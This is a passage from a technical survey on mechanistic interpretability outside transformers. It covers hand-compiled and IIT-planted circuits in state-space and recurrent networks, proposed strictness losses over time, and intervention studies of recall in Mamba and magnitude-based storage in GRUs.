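| More than half "x" | h ← h + 2x − 1 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

In the table, x and c are 1 when the current token is "x" or "c". "Since" is the only operator whose gate depends on the input, because the network has to erase its state at some tokens and keep it at others. Alsmann and colleagues suspect that models with fixed gates, such as S4, an earlier state-space design, cannot express it, but have not proved this. Fixed gates can track the position modulo m if they are matrices that mix the state, since such a matrix can move a 1 around a circle of m dimensions. This is enough to compute whether the current position is odd, but not whether the number of 1s in the input is odd.

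"Yesterday" stores the history in one number. Dividing by four at each step shifts older bits to less significant digits, so the four combinations of current and previous bit give four ranges that don't overlap. The combination "0 now, 1 before", for example, always gives a value between 1/4 and 1/3. The MLP computes the previous bit from the range. Older bits remain in the state until they fall below the available precision, although no later computation uses them. A method that looks for anything decodable from the state would find the bit from three steps back and might report it as part of the algorithm. The formula shows that this is a mistake, which is hard to show on trained networks.

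Alsmann and colleagues prove that, for every input and position, the dimension assigned to each part of the formula holds 1 if that part is true and 0 if it is false. The correct value of every intermediate variable is therefore known. But they developed the construction to prove what state-space models can express, and the networks it describes differ from Mamba. The gates are linear functions of the input, exact values of 0 and 1 are allowed, and there is no normalisation. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) also gives a proof by construction, using a hand-built model that predicts the next word from a fixed number of previous words. Restrictions on the eigenvalues of the state matrix control how far back its context extends.

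Transformers can also run programs written in temporal logic. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) introduces a Boolean version of RASP that can be translated to and from both temporal logic and an idealised transformer. These transformers recognise the same star-free languages as state-space models with non-negative gates, but each of their heads attends to exactly one position, which real attention only approximates. Programs in C-RASP, the restricted language of *Counting Like Transformers*, can be compiled into transformers with ordinary softmax attention. One such program checks whether more than half of the tokens so far are x. Alsmann and colleagues show that their logic covers all of C-RASP, as long as the precision of the state-space model grows slowly with the length of the input. One could therefore compile the same programs into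 both architectures and test a method on each. If the method succeeded on the transformers and failed on the state-space models, the failure could not be due to a difference between the tasks.

A source language for recurrent networks can use only the input up to the current position, because the network has not yet received the rest. Each operator also needs a rule for updating a state of fixed size, since an operator that uses only past input could still require the entire history, which such a state cannot hold. C-RASP and temporal logic with "since" meet both conditions. However, as Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) note in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, C-RASP cannot express a memory cell that keeps the last value written to it, whereas "since" does so with one gate. They also cite strong evidence that C-RASP marks the limit of what transformers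 learn in a way that carries over to longer inputs. Restricting a testbed to C-RASP would make the comparison between architectures fair, but it would exclude the programs that state-space models perform most naturally.

### Automata in older recurrent networks

Designing recurrent networks by hand is much older than transformers. Yang and colleagues mention that Kleene invented regular expressions in 1956 to analyse what early neural networks could compute. Sarrof and colleagues cite proofs from the 1990s, by Horne and Hush and by Indyk, that traditional recurrent networks, which apply a non-linear function inside the update, can emulate every finite automaton.

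A simple way to do this uses one unit for each combination of a state and a symbol, so parity needs four. The unit for "odd, 1" switches on when the total was odd before the current bit and the current bit is 1. It receives connections of weight 1 from each unit that leads to "odd" and from an input that is on when the bit is 1, and it switches on if the sum exceeds 1.5. On 1, 0, 1, 1 the active units are "even, 1", "odd, 0", "odd, 1" and "even, 1", and the last of these leads to "odd". None of the connections between units is negative. The limits on Mamba do not apply because the threshold can combine the old state with the new symbol, which a linear update can do only through its gate.

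Thresholds are hard to use with gradient-based training, but smooth units never reach exactly 0 or 1, so small errors could build up over a long input. In the 1990s, Omlin and Giles showed how to choose weights that keep the states distinct on inputs of any length. In the same decade, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can simulate any Turing machine. More recently, Kim and Bassett programmed reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with random internal connections, including one that runs a game of Pong.

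These constructions could supply a testbed with circuits of graded difficulty, since an automaton can have any number of states. The circuits would also differ in layout. The four-unit network and the sign-flipping network both compute parity, but the first spreads the answer over four units and the second stores it in a single number. If a method recovered only one of these layouts, that would show that it relies on an assumption about how networks store variables.

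### Cajal

*Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2026), presented at the programming languages conference PLDI, describes Cajal, the compiler that comes with both software and a proof of correctness. Cajal compiles a small language into linear recurrent networks. The language has Booleans, natural numbers, functions, conditionals and a loop that repeats an operation n times.

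Cajal's type system requires a program to use every variable exactly once along each path, because Cajal compiles programs to linear maps. A program that used a variable twice would in general have to multiply a vector by itself, which is not linear.

"True" becomes the vector [1, 0] and "false" becomes [0, 1]. A conditional calculates both branches and adds them, weighted by the two entries of the condition. A number n becomes a sequence with a 1 at place n and zeros everywhere else, so 0 is [1, 0, 0, …] and 2 is [0, 0, 1, …]. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues describe these encodings as occurring in time, because each place corresponds to one step of the recurrence. Adding 1 shifts the sequence one place to the right. The loop becomes a sum over all steps:

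result = n₀ · start + n₁ · f(start) + n₂ · f(f(start)) + …

where n₀, n₁, n₂ and so on are the entries of the sequence for n, and f is the operation to repeat. If f is "not" and the start is "true", the recurrence runs through [1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0]. For n = 2 the sum keeps only the third of these, so the result is "true". The program thus computes whether n is even. The matrix for "not" swaps the two entries and has an eigenvalue of −1, which is what Grazzi and colleagues show parity requires.

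Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that every well-typed program finishes. They also prove that if a complete program returns a Boolean or a number, the compiled network returns the vector for that value and no other. The compiler is about 200 lines of Python.

Cajal is designed for differentiable programming, in which a programmer specifies part of a network and gradient descent learns the rest. Two experiments tested whether specifying part of the network helps learning. In the first, the network had to blur an image of a handwritten digit vertically as many times as the digit indicated. The loop was compiled, while small convolutional networks learned to read the digit and perform the blur. One comparison model replaced the compiled loop with a random matrix of the same shape, and the other was an ordinary convolutional network with no loop. With 60,000 training images, the compiled model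 learned to blur each digit by the right amount, whereas the ordinary network blurred them all about equally.

The model with the random matrix learned the task about as well as the compiled one. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues conclude that the benefits persist when the compiler preserves only the types of a program. For a testbed, this means that good performance doesn't show that the planted program is responsible for it. The task in the second experiment was to blur only odd digits. The compiled model had the best image quality, mainly because it returned even digits unchanged, and its blurring was no better than before.

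The learned parts can also break an assumption of the proof, which is that the loop receives a proper number, with a single 1 in its sequence. A learned digit reader can instead output an equal mix of the numbers 1 and 2, and the loop then returns the average of an image blurred once and an image blurred twice. No Cajal program has such a value, so the labels in the source code would no longer describe the network. This could not happen in a testbed of fully compiled networks.

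Cajal would need to define its time steps differently for that purpose. Each step is one repetition of a loop, whereas a recurrent language model takes one step per token it reads, and Cajal has no type for sequences. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues plan to add lists and trees, but they expect these to compile into networks that follow the branching of the data. Compiled programs also contain no non-linear parts, so they have nothing like Mamba's layers.

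### The missing testbed

Tracr compiles programs into transformers. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent compiler for Mamba or any other state-space model, although unpublished code may exist. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections of RASP programs as benchmarks, InterpBench and TracrBench (121 programs), and both compile into transformers. Sah's arithmetic circuit for Qwen runs in recurrent layers but bypasses their memory.

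The theory covers most of what such a compiler would need, and the remaining work is largely engineering, such as finding values of Δ that give the right gates and dealing with normalisation. Some of it also involves choosing what to plant. Each Mamba layer contains a short convolution that reaches back over the last few tokens, so a compiler could fetch the previous token from there or from the state. Sarrof and colleagues needed two layers to construct a network that recalls the last bit written to memory, with the first layer storing the preceding token. When they trained Mamba on the task, one layer was enough, and they suspect that the convolution replaced the first layer. If they are right, a testbed that always fetched the previous token from the state would have accurate ground truth for its own networks, but those networks would work differently from trained ones.

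## Training chosen circuits into networks that are not transformers

Training a circuit into a network requires less of the architecture than compiling one does. Interchange intervention training (IIT) only needs sites where one activation can replace another, and gradients that pass through the replacement, so it could plant circuits in architectures that have no compiler. Geiger and colleagues used it to plant variables in a convolutional network and a recurrent network, as well as in BERT.

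### Four digits in a convolutional network

The convolutional network was ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. Its input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and it must name the digit selected by the pointer at the top left. A pointer of 0 to 3 selects the top right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom left and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The simple model has one variable for each of the four digits and looks up the answer from them. The training images never have a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test set measures whether the network handles these missing cases.

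Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer into quadrants and assigned each quadrant to the digit directly beneath it. Other divisions of the layer did not work, probably because convolution keeps information near where it entered. Layers closer to the output did not work either. Because all four variables are digits, they also made swaps between quadrants, such as pasting the source's bottom left quadrant into the base's top right.

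They compared IIT with training small classifiers to read each digit from its quadrant, and with swapping quadrants of the images themselves to make extra training examples.

| Training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, test data | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| With classifiers | 99.64% | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
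| With swapped images | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT, same quadrant only | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| IIT, across quadrants | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT across quadrants, with classifiers | 99.60% | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

The network in the fourth row follows the algorithm after 99.47% of swaps on training data but only 16.88% on test data. This is probably because no training image has a 1 at the top right, so swapping the same quadrant between two training images can never put one there. Swaps across quadrants can, and so can swapped images. The answer key for a planted circuit therefore holds only for the kinds of input and swap used in training.

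The planted site is also very early in the network. Only one of ResNet18's 18 layers of weights comes before it, so each quadrant still holds something close to an image of its digit. Swapping quadrants is therefore much like swapping parts of the input, which would explain why the network trained on swapped images does nearly as well as the one trained with IIT. It would also explain the 88.80% after ordinary training, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to the locality of convolutions. The alignment map labels the site "top right digit", but the network has hardly begun to recognise the digit there. A testbed for circuit discovery would need variables planted deeper, perhaps in separate channels (the different filters' outputs at each position) instead of separate regions. The four quadrants also fill the whole layer, so it has no activations outside the planted variables for a strictness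 loss to act on.

### Commands in a recurrent network

The recurrent network receives a command, such as "walk to the small red circle", and a grid containing several objects. It must output the actions that take an agent to the right object. A convolutional network encodes the grid, an LSTM reads the command, and a second LSTM produces the actions one by one while attending to both.

The simple model extracts the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target, and calculates its vertical and horizontal distances from the agent. Geiger and colleagues planted the three properties in the first LSTM's 75-dimensional output at the noun, using 25 dimensions for each. They planted each distance in one half of the second LSTM's 100-dimensional initial state.

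The tests used four kinds of input that were missing from training: yellow squares, small cylinders, targets to the south-west of the agent, and routes of 11 to 13 actions. An output counted as correct only if the whole sequence of actions was right.

| Missing from training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, IIT | Accuracy, IIT with classifiers | IIA, ordinary | IIA, IIT | IIA, IIT with classifiers |
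|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 56.0% | 74.1% | 80.4% | 44.3% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| Size | 41.7% | 65.7% | 74.8% | 35.6% | 65.2% | 75.3% |
| Direction | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 11.8% |
| Length | 5.7% | 10.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 8.5% |

IIT helped in every row, but even the best network followed the algorithm after only three quarters of swaps on new sizes and fewer than a tenth on longer routes. These are hard tests of generalisation, and a testbed could use only familiar inputs. Geiger and colleagues also report that the choice of sites substantially affected the results, as the choice of layer did in BERT.

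More importantly for recurrent networks, each variable in this design exists at a single moment, with the properties in one output vector and the distances in one starting state. The simple model treats the whole sequence of actions as one output, so it doesn't specify how the second LSTM should keep track of the remaining distance as the agent moves. The experiment therefore didn't plant a recurrent computation, such as updating a parity bit at every step.

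### Sites in a recurrent layer

Before planting a recurrent computation, one has to choose where to put its variables. The state is the obvious place in a simple recurrent network, but a Mamba layer offers more choices. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) describes the layer's input as following two branches. One goes through a short convolution and then into the state update. The other skips both and becomes an output gate, which multiplies what the layer reads from its state. This gate is separate from the factor that controls how much of the old state is kept. A final projection produces the layer's output.

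| Site at step t | Layer inputs it depends on | What a swap affects directly |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution output | Steps t − 3 to t | What the layer writes, keeps and reads at step t |
| Factor on the old state | Steps t − 3 to t | How much of the past survives step t |
| State | All steps up to t | Output at step t and all later states of this layer |
| Output gate | Step t | Output at step t |
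| Layer output | All steps up to t | Later layers |

Swapping a layer's state and swapping its output test different things, because only the state swap changes the information that the layer carries forward. After an output swap at step t, the state still holds the base input's history, which the layer uses at the next step.

Even swapping the state doesn't replace everything the layer carries forward, because the convolution also reads the last few tokens. After the experimenter swaps the state at step t, the convolution at step t + 1 still reads the base's inputs from steps t − 2 to t. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that a trained Mamba model uses the convolution to combine two neighbouring tokens before writing them into the state at the following position. To replace everything the layer carries forward, the experimenter must also swap the last three inputs to the convolution. Other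 layers have their own states, which may hold the same information.

Recurrent networks also pose a practical problem for intervention software, which usually attaches a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the network calls a given component. A recurrent network calls the same component at every step, so a simple hook would intervene at every step. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that counts the calls and intervenes only at the chosen step. The library also supports IIT, and the step in the source can differ from the step in the base. The software in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) instead provides a separate hook for the state at each token. The tools for planting a circuit in a recurrent layer therefore largely exist.

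### One variable or one per step

The usual formal treatment of a recurrent network unrolls it in time and gives each variable, such as the parity bit, a separate copy for each step, even though the network uses the same weights throughout. The copies form a chain without cycles, and a swap at step t changes only the states that come after it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies this treatment to language models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of words. It overwrites the vector at one step and lets the model recompute all later ones as usual.

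With unrolling, the experimenter has to decide which copies to align. Aligning only one is risky, because shared weights don't guarantee that a variable stays in the same place. In an invented example, a network's state is two numbers that start at 1 and 0. At each step they swap places, and both change sign if the bit is 1. The output is their sum.

| Step | Bit | First number | Second number | Sum |
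|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The sum is always the correct parity, but the number that holds it alternates. Suppose the experimenter assigns parity to the first number and trains only with swaps after step 2. This network would pass perfectly, because at step 2 the first number holds the parity and the second is 0 on every input. After step 3, swapping the first number would replace 0 with 0. Training with swaps at every step would rule this network out. (A single Mamba layer couldn't implement this particular network, since the numbers in its state don't mix.)

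One can also swap between steps, pasting the source's state after step 6 into the base after step 3. This is similar to the swaps across quadrants in ResNet18, but across time. It suits a variable like parity, which should mean the same at every step, and it forces the network to encode that variable the same way throughout.

The other formal treatment allows models with cycles. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates it with bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. From [3, 2, 1], the first pass gives [2, 1, 3], the second gives [1, 2, 3], and further passes change nothing. The unrolled model has a separate variable for each place in the list after each pass. Geiger and colleagues merge all the variables for one place into a single variable that records the place's value after every pass. The first place has the value (2, 1, 1, …) and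 the second has (1, 2, 2, …).

These merged variables depend on each other. The second entry for the first place is the smaller of the two first entries, and the second entry for the second place is the larger. The model therefore has an arrow in each direction, although the original process never runs backwards in time. A solution of the cyclic model is a set of histories that are consistent with one another. Finally, Geiger and colleagues keep only the value at which each history settles, which leaves a model that maps an unsorted list to a sorted one.

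For a parity network, merging would turn the parity bits at all steps into one variable. Intervening on it would replace the bit at every step with the source's bit, so the network would give the source's answers whatever the base's later inputs were. This could show that the output depends on this part of the state, but not how the network updates it. Swapping the bit at a single step tests the update, because the network must apply it to the new value. A testbed for recurrent algorithms therefore needs the unrolled model. The cyclic model is better suited to networks that run until they settle, where only the final values matter.

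Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used IIT to plant a simulator of blood sugar in type 1 diabetes in a feed-forward network. The simulator updates 13 quantities step by step, while the network has one module per quantity and predicts the result in a single step. Because the simulator has feedback, collapsing its steps created two cycles, one between glucose in the blood and in tissue, and one between insulin in the blood and in the liver. Esponera and Cinà broke the cycles by deleting terms from the simulator's equations.

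They trained on 160 virtual patients and tested on 30 others. With the altered simulator as the target, IIT gave lower average errors than ordinary training at all four prediction times, from 30 minutes to two hours after breakfast. But the results of the repeated runs overlapped, and they did not test the difference for statistical significance. With the deleted terms restored, none of four network designs, including one that merged the modules in each cycle, improved on every measure at every prediction time. The IIT loss fell during training but did not reach zero, so the network followed the altered simulator only approximately. Esponera and Cinà leave LSTMs to future work, along with separate variables for each time step, which they expect to need much larger datasets.

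### Strictness over time

Neither of the two 2022 experiments included a strictness loss, which Gupta and colleagues introduced later. In a transformer they could simply list the unused heads and MLPs. In a recurrent network every later state depends on every earlier one, so no time step is outside the circuit. One can instead divide the state itself. Let hₜ = (aₜ, uₜ), where the dimensions in a stand for variables of the algorithm and those in u stand for nothing. The following losses are an adaptation of IIT and its strict version to this case, and have not appeared in any known published work:

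IIT loss = Σ Loss( Hₖ(b, Vₜ ← s), Lₖ(b, aₜ ← s) )

Strictness loss = Σ Loss( y_b,k , Lₖ(b, uₜ ← s) )

Both sums run over pairs of inputs b and s, steps t, and output steps k from t onwards. Hₖ and Lₖ are the outputs of the algorithm and the network at step k, and y_b,k is the correct answer for the base at that step. After a swap at step t, the network continues with its own updates. Information in u might not affect the answer until an update copies it into a several steps later, so the sum has to include the later outputs. If the network answers only at the end, k is always the last step.

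With the strictness loss, the algorithm needs a separate variable for everything a recurrent network must remember. Suppose the task is to repeat the first token at the end of the input. A program for transformers needs no variable for memory, because the last position can attend directly to the first. A recurrent network must carry the token in its state through all the steps in between. If the algorithm has no variable for the token, the network can only store it in u, and the loss then penalises the only way the network could solve the task. The RASP programs behind InterpBench would therefore need rewriting to add such variables, just as they would for a compiler.

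Another problem is a new form of the loophole that Gupta and colleagues found for components with constant output. A counter of time steps has the same value at step t on every input, so swapping it between two inputs at the same step changes nothing. Suppose a network keeps the running mean of `frac_prevs` in a and counts steps in u. Its strictness loss would be zero even though every update uses the counter. Swapping the counter between different steps reveals its effect. On "xacx", the mean after two steps is 1/2 and the counter is 2. If the counter is replaced with the value 4 from a later step of the source, the next update divides by 5 instead of 3 and gives 1/2 + (0 − 1/2)/5 = 2/5 instead of 1/3. The experimenter could then add the counter to the algorithm and assign it to dimensions in a.

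The number of dimensions of u that the experimenter swaps at once also matters. Swapping all of them can hide effects that cancel, like those of the two unused nodes in the 3x + 2 network, while swapping one at a time can miss backup copies. The random subsets that Anders and Garriga-Alonso used for transformers would expose both problems.

Dividing the state by dimensions assumes that separate variables can have separate directions, but some trained networks don't store information this way. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) found small recurrent networks in which no rotation of the state can separate the stored items. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues cite these "onion" representations as a case that may require non-linear translations. The losses above train a network to keep its variables in separate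 directions, so a method that looks only for linear subspaces could pass the test and still fail on networks with onion representations. The testbed could also include harder cases, with variables planted behind a fixed non-linear but reversible translation.

### Other attempts since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a strict version of IIT for recurrent, state-space or mixture-of-experts networks. (A mixture-of-experts network sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.) Several papers use interchange interventions during training for other purposes, but most of their methods lack something required to plant a circuit.

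Gao, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Diminutive Causal Structure into Graph Representation Learning*, work with graph networks, which pass information between connected nodes. In one task, each graph contains the words of a film comment, linked by grammar, and the network predicts whether the comment is positive. They want the network to learn that "but" signals a contrast, although only about 5% of the comments contain the word. They average the features of selected nodes in a middle layer and train an added classifier to detect "but" from the result. Their intervention changes which nodes are selected, for instance by dropping "but" and everything after it, and the classifier must then classify the word as absent.

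Gao and colleagues aimed to improve performance, and they report better performance on several datasets. But their method puts nothing from a source run into a base run, and the training signal comes from the added classifier instead of the network's answer. The method makes information about "but" available in the middle layer without ensuring that the network uses it. The ResNet18 results show how little a network can use information made available this way, since IIA was almost the same after training classifiers on the quadrants as after ordinary training.

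*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes IIT as a way to make a network ignore irrelevant inputs. The source differs from the base only in those inputs, and the network must give the same answer after a hidden layer's activations are replaced with those from the source. If the whole layer is replaced and no connections bypass it, the output is the network's answer to the source, so the loss constrains behaviour but not where any variable is stored. *CAuSE* (2025) uses IIT to make one neural network mirror the internal decisions of a classifier that it aims to explain in words. This is closer to the original method, but because the classifier is also a neural network, matching it doesn't provide a known algorithm.

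*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) is the closest recent work to planting a recurrent algorithm, though it doesn't use interchange interventions. It adds a block that runs several times with the same weights, so the recurrence is over rounds of computation, not over tokens. The task gives rules for who passes to whom, in scrambled order, such as "Ben passes to Max", "Max passes to Eve" and "Eve passes to Kai". Starting from Ben, the block should reach Max after one round, Eve after two and Kai after three. During training, the component that reads the final answer also reads the state after every round, and the loss compares each reading with the correct name. A later stage removes these intermediate labels to test whether the step-by-step mechanism survives.

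This supervision specifies what the state should contain after each round, which supplies much of the answer key, but it doesn't ensure that the next round uses that content. The network could instead keep the starting name and a count of rounds, and recompute each answer from the rules. An interchange intervention would distinguish the two. Suppose the experimenter takes the part of the state that encodes "Eve" in another run with the same rules, and uses it to replace the part that encodes "Max" after the first round. A step-by-step network should then reach Kai after the second round, while a network that recomputes from Ben would still give Eve.

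## What tests of intervention methods outside transformers have found

No strict planted testbed exists for recurrent or state-space networks, so nobody seems to have run a circuit-finding method on one. Researchers have instead tried intervention methods on other networks. In a few cases they knew the network's mechanism, but more often they knew only the correct algorithm for the task, and for language models trained on ordinary text they knew neither. The less they knew, the harder it is to tell whether a method gave the right answer.

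### Recurrent networks with known mechanisms

The closest thing to a planted test comes from computational neuroscience, where researchers use recurrent networks to model brain circuits. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a circuit discovery method for these networks. A neuron in a recurrent network may matter only at some time steps, and its weights or average activity don't show which ones.

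One of the method's two techniques is windowed ablation, which disables neurons for a limited stretch of time steps. This can distinguish a neuron that helps store an item from one that helps hold it afterwards. Disabling neurons throughout can't distinguish them, because the network would lose the item in either case.

The second technique estimates how strongly the neurons influence one another at each step, using the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every neuron's new value with respect to every neuron's old value. In a standard recurrent network with the update hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + input), the influence of neuron j on neuron i at step t is Wᵢⱼ(1 − h²), where h is neuron i's value at that step. If the weight Wᵢⱼ is 2, the influence is 1.98 when h is 0.1, but only 0.04 when h is 0.99, because a neuron that close to its maximum can hardly respond. The same connection can therefore be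 part of the working circuit at one step and have almost no effect at the next. Researchers have long linearised recurrent networks around fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged, whereas this technique linearises the network at every state along its path.

*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* reports that its method recovers circuits with high precision on synthetic tasks with known mechanisms, and that it is more robust than selecting neurons by correlation. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, names two such tasks, one of which uses a ring attractor. This is a network whose neurons form a circle and hold a bump of activity at one point on it. The bump's position can store a direction, such as the way an animal is facing. The method recovered the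 neurons responsible for bumps that stay still, travel around the ring or jump across it.

The other task is inference in a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits outputs whose probabilities depend on the current state. The network must infer the state from the outputs. The circuits that the method found decoded the hidden state as well as the full network did, and they continued to work when noise was added.

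These results are not equally strong. Ring attractors are usually wired by hand, in which case the mechanism is planted and the experimenter can check every neuron. For the hidden Markov model, the optimal calculation follows from probability theory, but a network can approximate it in many ways. Finding that a circuit decodes as well as the full network shows only that the circuit is faithful. A method that reports only its strongest candidates can have high precision and still miss most of the circuit. Correlation is also an easy baseline to beat, so a comparison with other intervention methods, such as attribution patching, would be more informative.

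*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery* also applies the method to trained networks in which each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, as most biological neurons do. The networks have to store a value and update it according to a rule that depends on context. Recurrent excitation dominated the circuits for holding the value, while the circuits for changing it also used inhibitory neurons. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same and a separate gating circuit reorganised. The method was designed to produce findings like these, but they can't be checked against a known circuit because the networks learned theirs through training.

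### Known tasks, unknown mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to generate the outputs of a hidden Markov model instead of inferring its states. They found that random input keeps a trained network's state moving along closed orbits, and without this noise the state settles at a single point. One population of neurons accumulates the noise, and a group they call "kick neurons" then pushes the network into its next state. Ablating the kick neurons stopped the transitions, and enhancing them made the network overshoot.

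The interventions are good evidence that these neurons trigger transitions. But only the hidden Markov model was known beforehand, and it gives the probability of each transition but contains nothing that corresponds to a kick neuron. If another method had returned different neurons, researchers could not have used the hidden Markov model to decide which answer was right. The networks that He and colleagues trained on parity have the same limitation, because the correct outputs were known but the number of units that would hold the parity bit was not.

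*AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, suggests that a network can be hard to understand even when its task is simple. Its best-studied models are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, which an ordinary program can do in a few lines. One way to measure understanding of such a network is to estimate a property such as its accuracy from its mechanism, and check whether the estimate is as good as one obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. *AlgZoo* says that achieving this for most of its larger models, including one with 432 parameters, would be a major research breakthrough.

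### Recall in transformers and state-space models

In associative recall, researchers know the task and also have a specific theory of the mechanism. The input is a list of keys and values followed by one of the keys, and the network must give the matching value. For example, the answer to "K 4 M 7 P 2 M" is 7. Researchers generally think transformers do this by induction, in two steps. An early layer records, at the position of the 7, that the previous token was M. When M appears again as the query, a later layer finds that position and copies the 7.

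In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested whether other architectures work the same way as transformers. They trained seven kinds of small network on lists of 32 key-value pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. To remove the information needed for the answer, they replaced the relevant key in the list with another token. They then restored the original activation at a single position in the input to the second layer. This is an interchange intervention with the corrupted list as the base and the intact list as the source.

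The position at which the answer comes back indicates how the network works. If the answer comes back at the value, the first layer has moved the key there, as the theory of induction predicts. If it comes back at the query, the first layer has done the entire retrieval. If it comes back at the key, the first layer has moved nothing, and the second layer does the retrieval. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for the largest networks of five kinds.

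| Architecture | Intact list | Corrupted key | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

The transformer uses induction, and so does Based, which alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute. In the other three, the first layer performs the whole task. The pattern is unusually clean, with almost all the lost probability returning at one position.

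This evidence suggests that Mamba doesn't use induction, but Arora and colleagues then examined the short convolution that precedes the state update. Mamba could learn the task when this convolution covered two tokens instead of the usual four, but not when it covered one or was missing. They corrupted the key again and restored the convolution's output at various positions. In nine of the ten Mamba networks with more than negligible performance, the first layer's convolution had moved the key to the *next key* in the list. In the example above, the next key is P, and a four-token convolution at P also reads M and 7, so the state update can then store that pair in one step. In the tenth network, the key moved to the value, as it does in a transformer, but in the second layer.

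Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does induction after all, because it first associates the key with the value and then retrieves the value. Both experiments used the same kind of intervention on the same kind of network, but they reached different conclusions because the second used sites inside the layer. Nothing in the first experiment showed that its sites were too coarse. The second conclusion also depends on a broader definition of induction, under which the pair may be stored at the following key. If the circuit had been planted, its makers would have fixed both the sites and the definition in advance, and it would have been clear that the first conclusion was incomplete.

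The mechanism also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, associative treecall, in which a random grammar generates the text and the network must give the parent of a queried token in the resulting tree. A token and its parent can be any number of positions apart, so a network can't pair them by looking at fixed distances. Most architectures used the same mechanism as before, and Mamba performed best overall. This time Mamba could also learn the task without its convolution, and the largest network of this kind gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly more than Based at 92.2%. It had learned the two-layer induction of a transformer, and restoring the activation at the value recovered most of its performance.

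Gradient descent finds two circuits for recall in Mamba, one that pairs tokens in the convolution and one that pairs them in the state. A method that works on one may not intervene at the right sites for the other, so a testbed for Mamba could include both.

### A variable stored as a magnitude

In all of these experiments the intervention could reach the information if the experimenter chose the right place. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* describes a case in which a standard method fails wherever one applies it. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and repeat them. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose update is

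hₜ = (1 − z) hₜ₋₁ + z u

where u is a candidate for the new state and z is a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. While repeating the sequence, the network receives each of its own outputs as its next input. Networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task. The smallest repeated 95% of sequences without error, and those with 128 numbers or more made practically no errors.

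The state at the end of the input must hold the whole sequence. Csordás and colleagues tested the natural guess that each position has its own subspace. They used distributed interchange interventions, which replace part of the state from one input (the base) with the same part of the state from another (the source). They trained a rotation of the state, and a rule that assigns each rotated dimension to at most one position, to make these swaps succeed as often as possible. If the base is "x m y r" and the source is "k q p s", swapping the subspaces for the first and third positions should make the network output "k m p r". They counted a swap as successful only if the entire output sequence was correct.

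This worked for large networks and failed completely for small ones. Next they tried subspaces that each hold a pair of neighbouring tokens. A network could use such pairs to look up what follows the token it has just output. These subspaces explained the medium-sized networks but not the smallest. The last row of the table gives the result of a third kind of intervention, described below.

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
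|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Change of magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

To check whether the search had missed the subspaces, Csordás and colleagues ran it on control networks that were just as small but did not receive their own outputs as inputs. The search succeeded on these networks, so small states alone do not make it fail.

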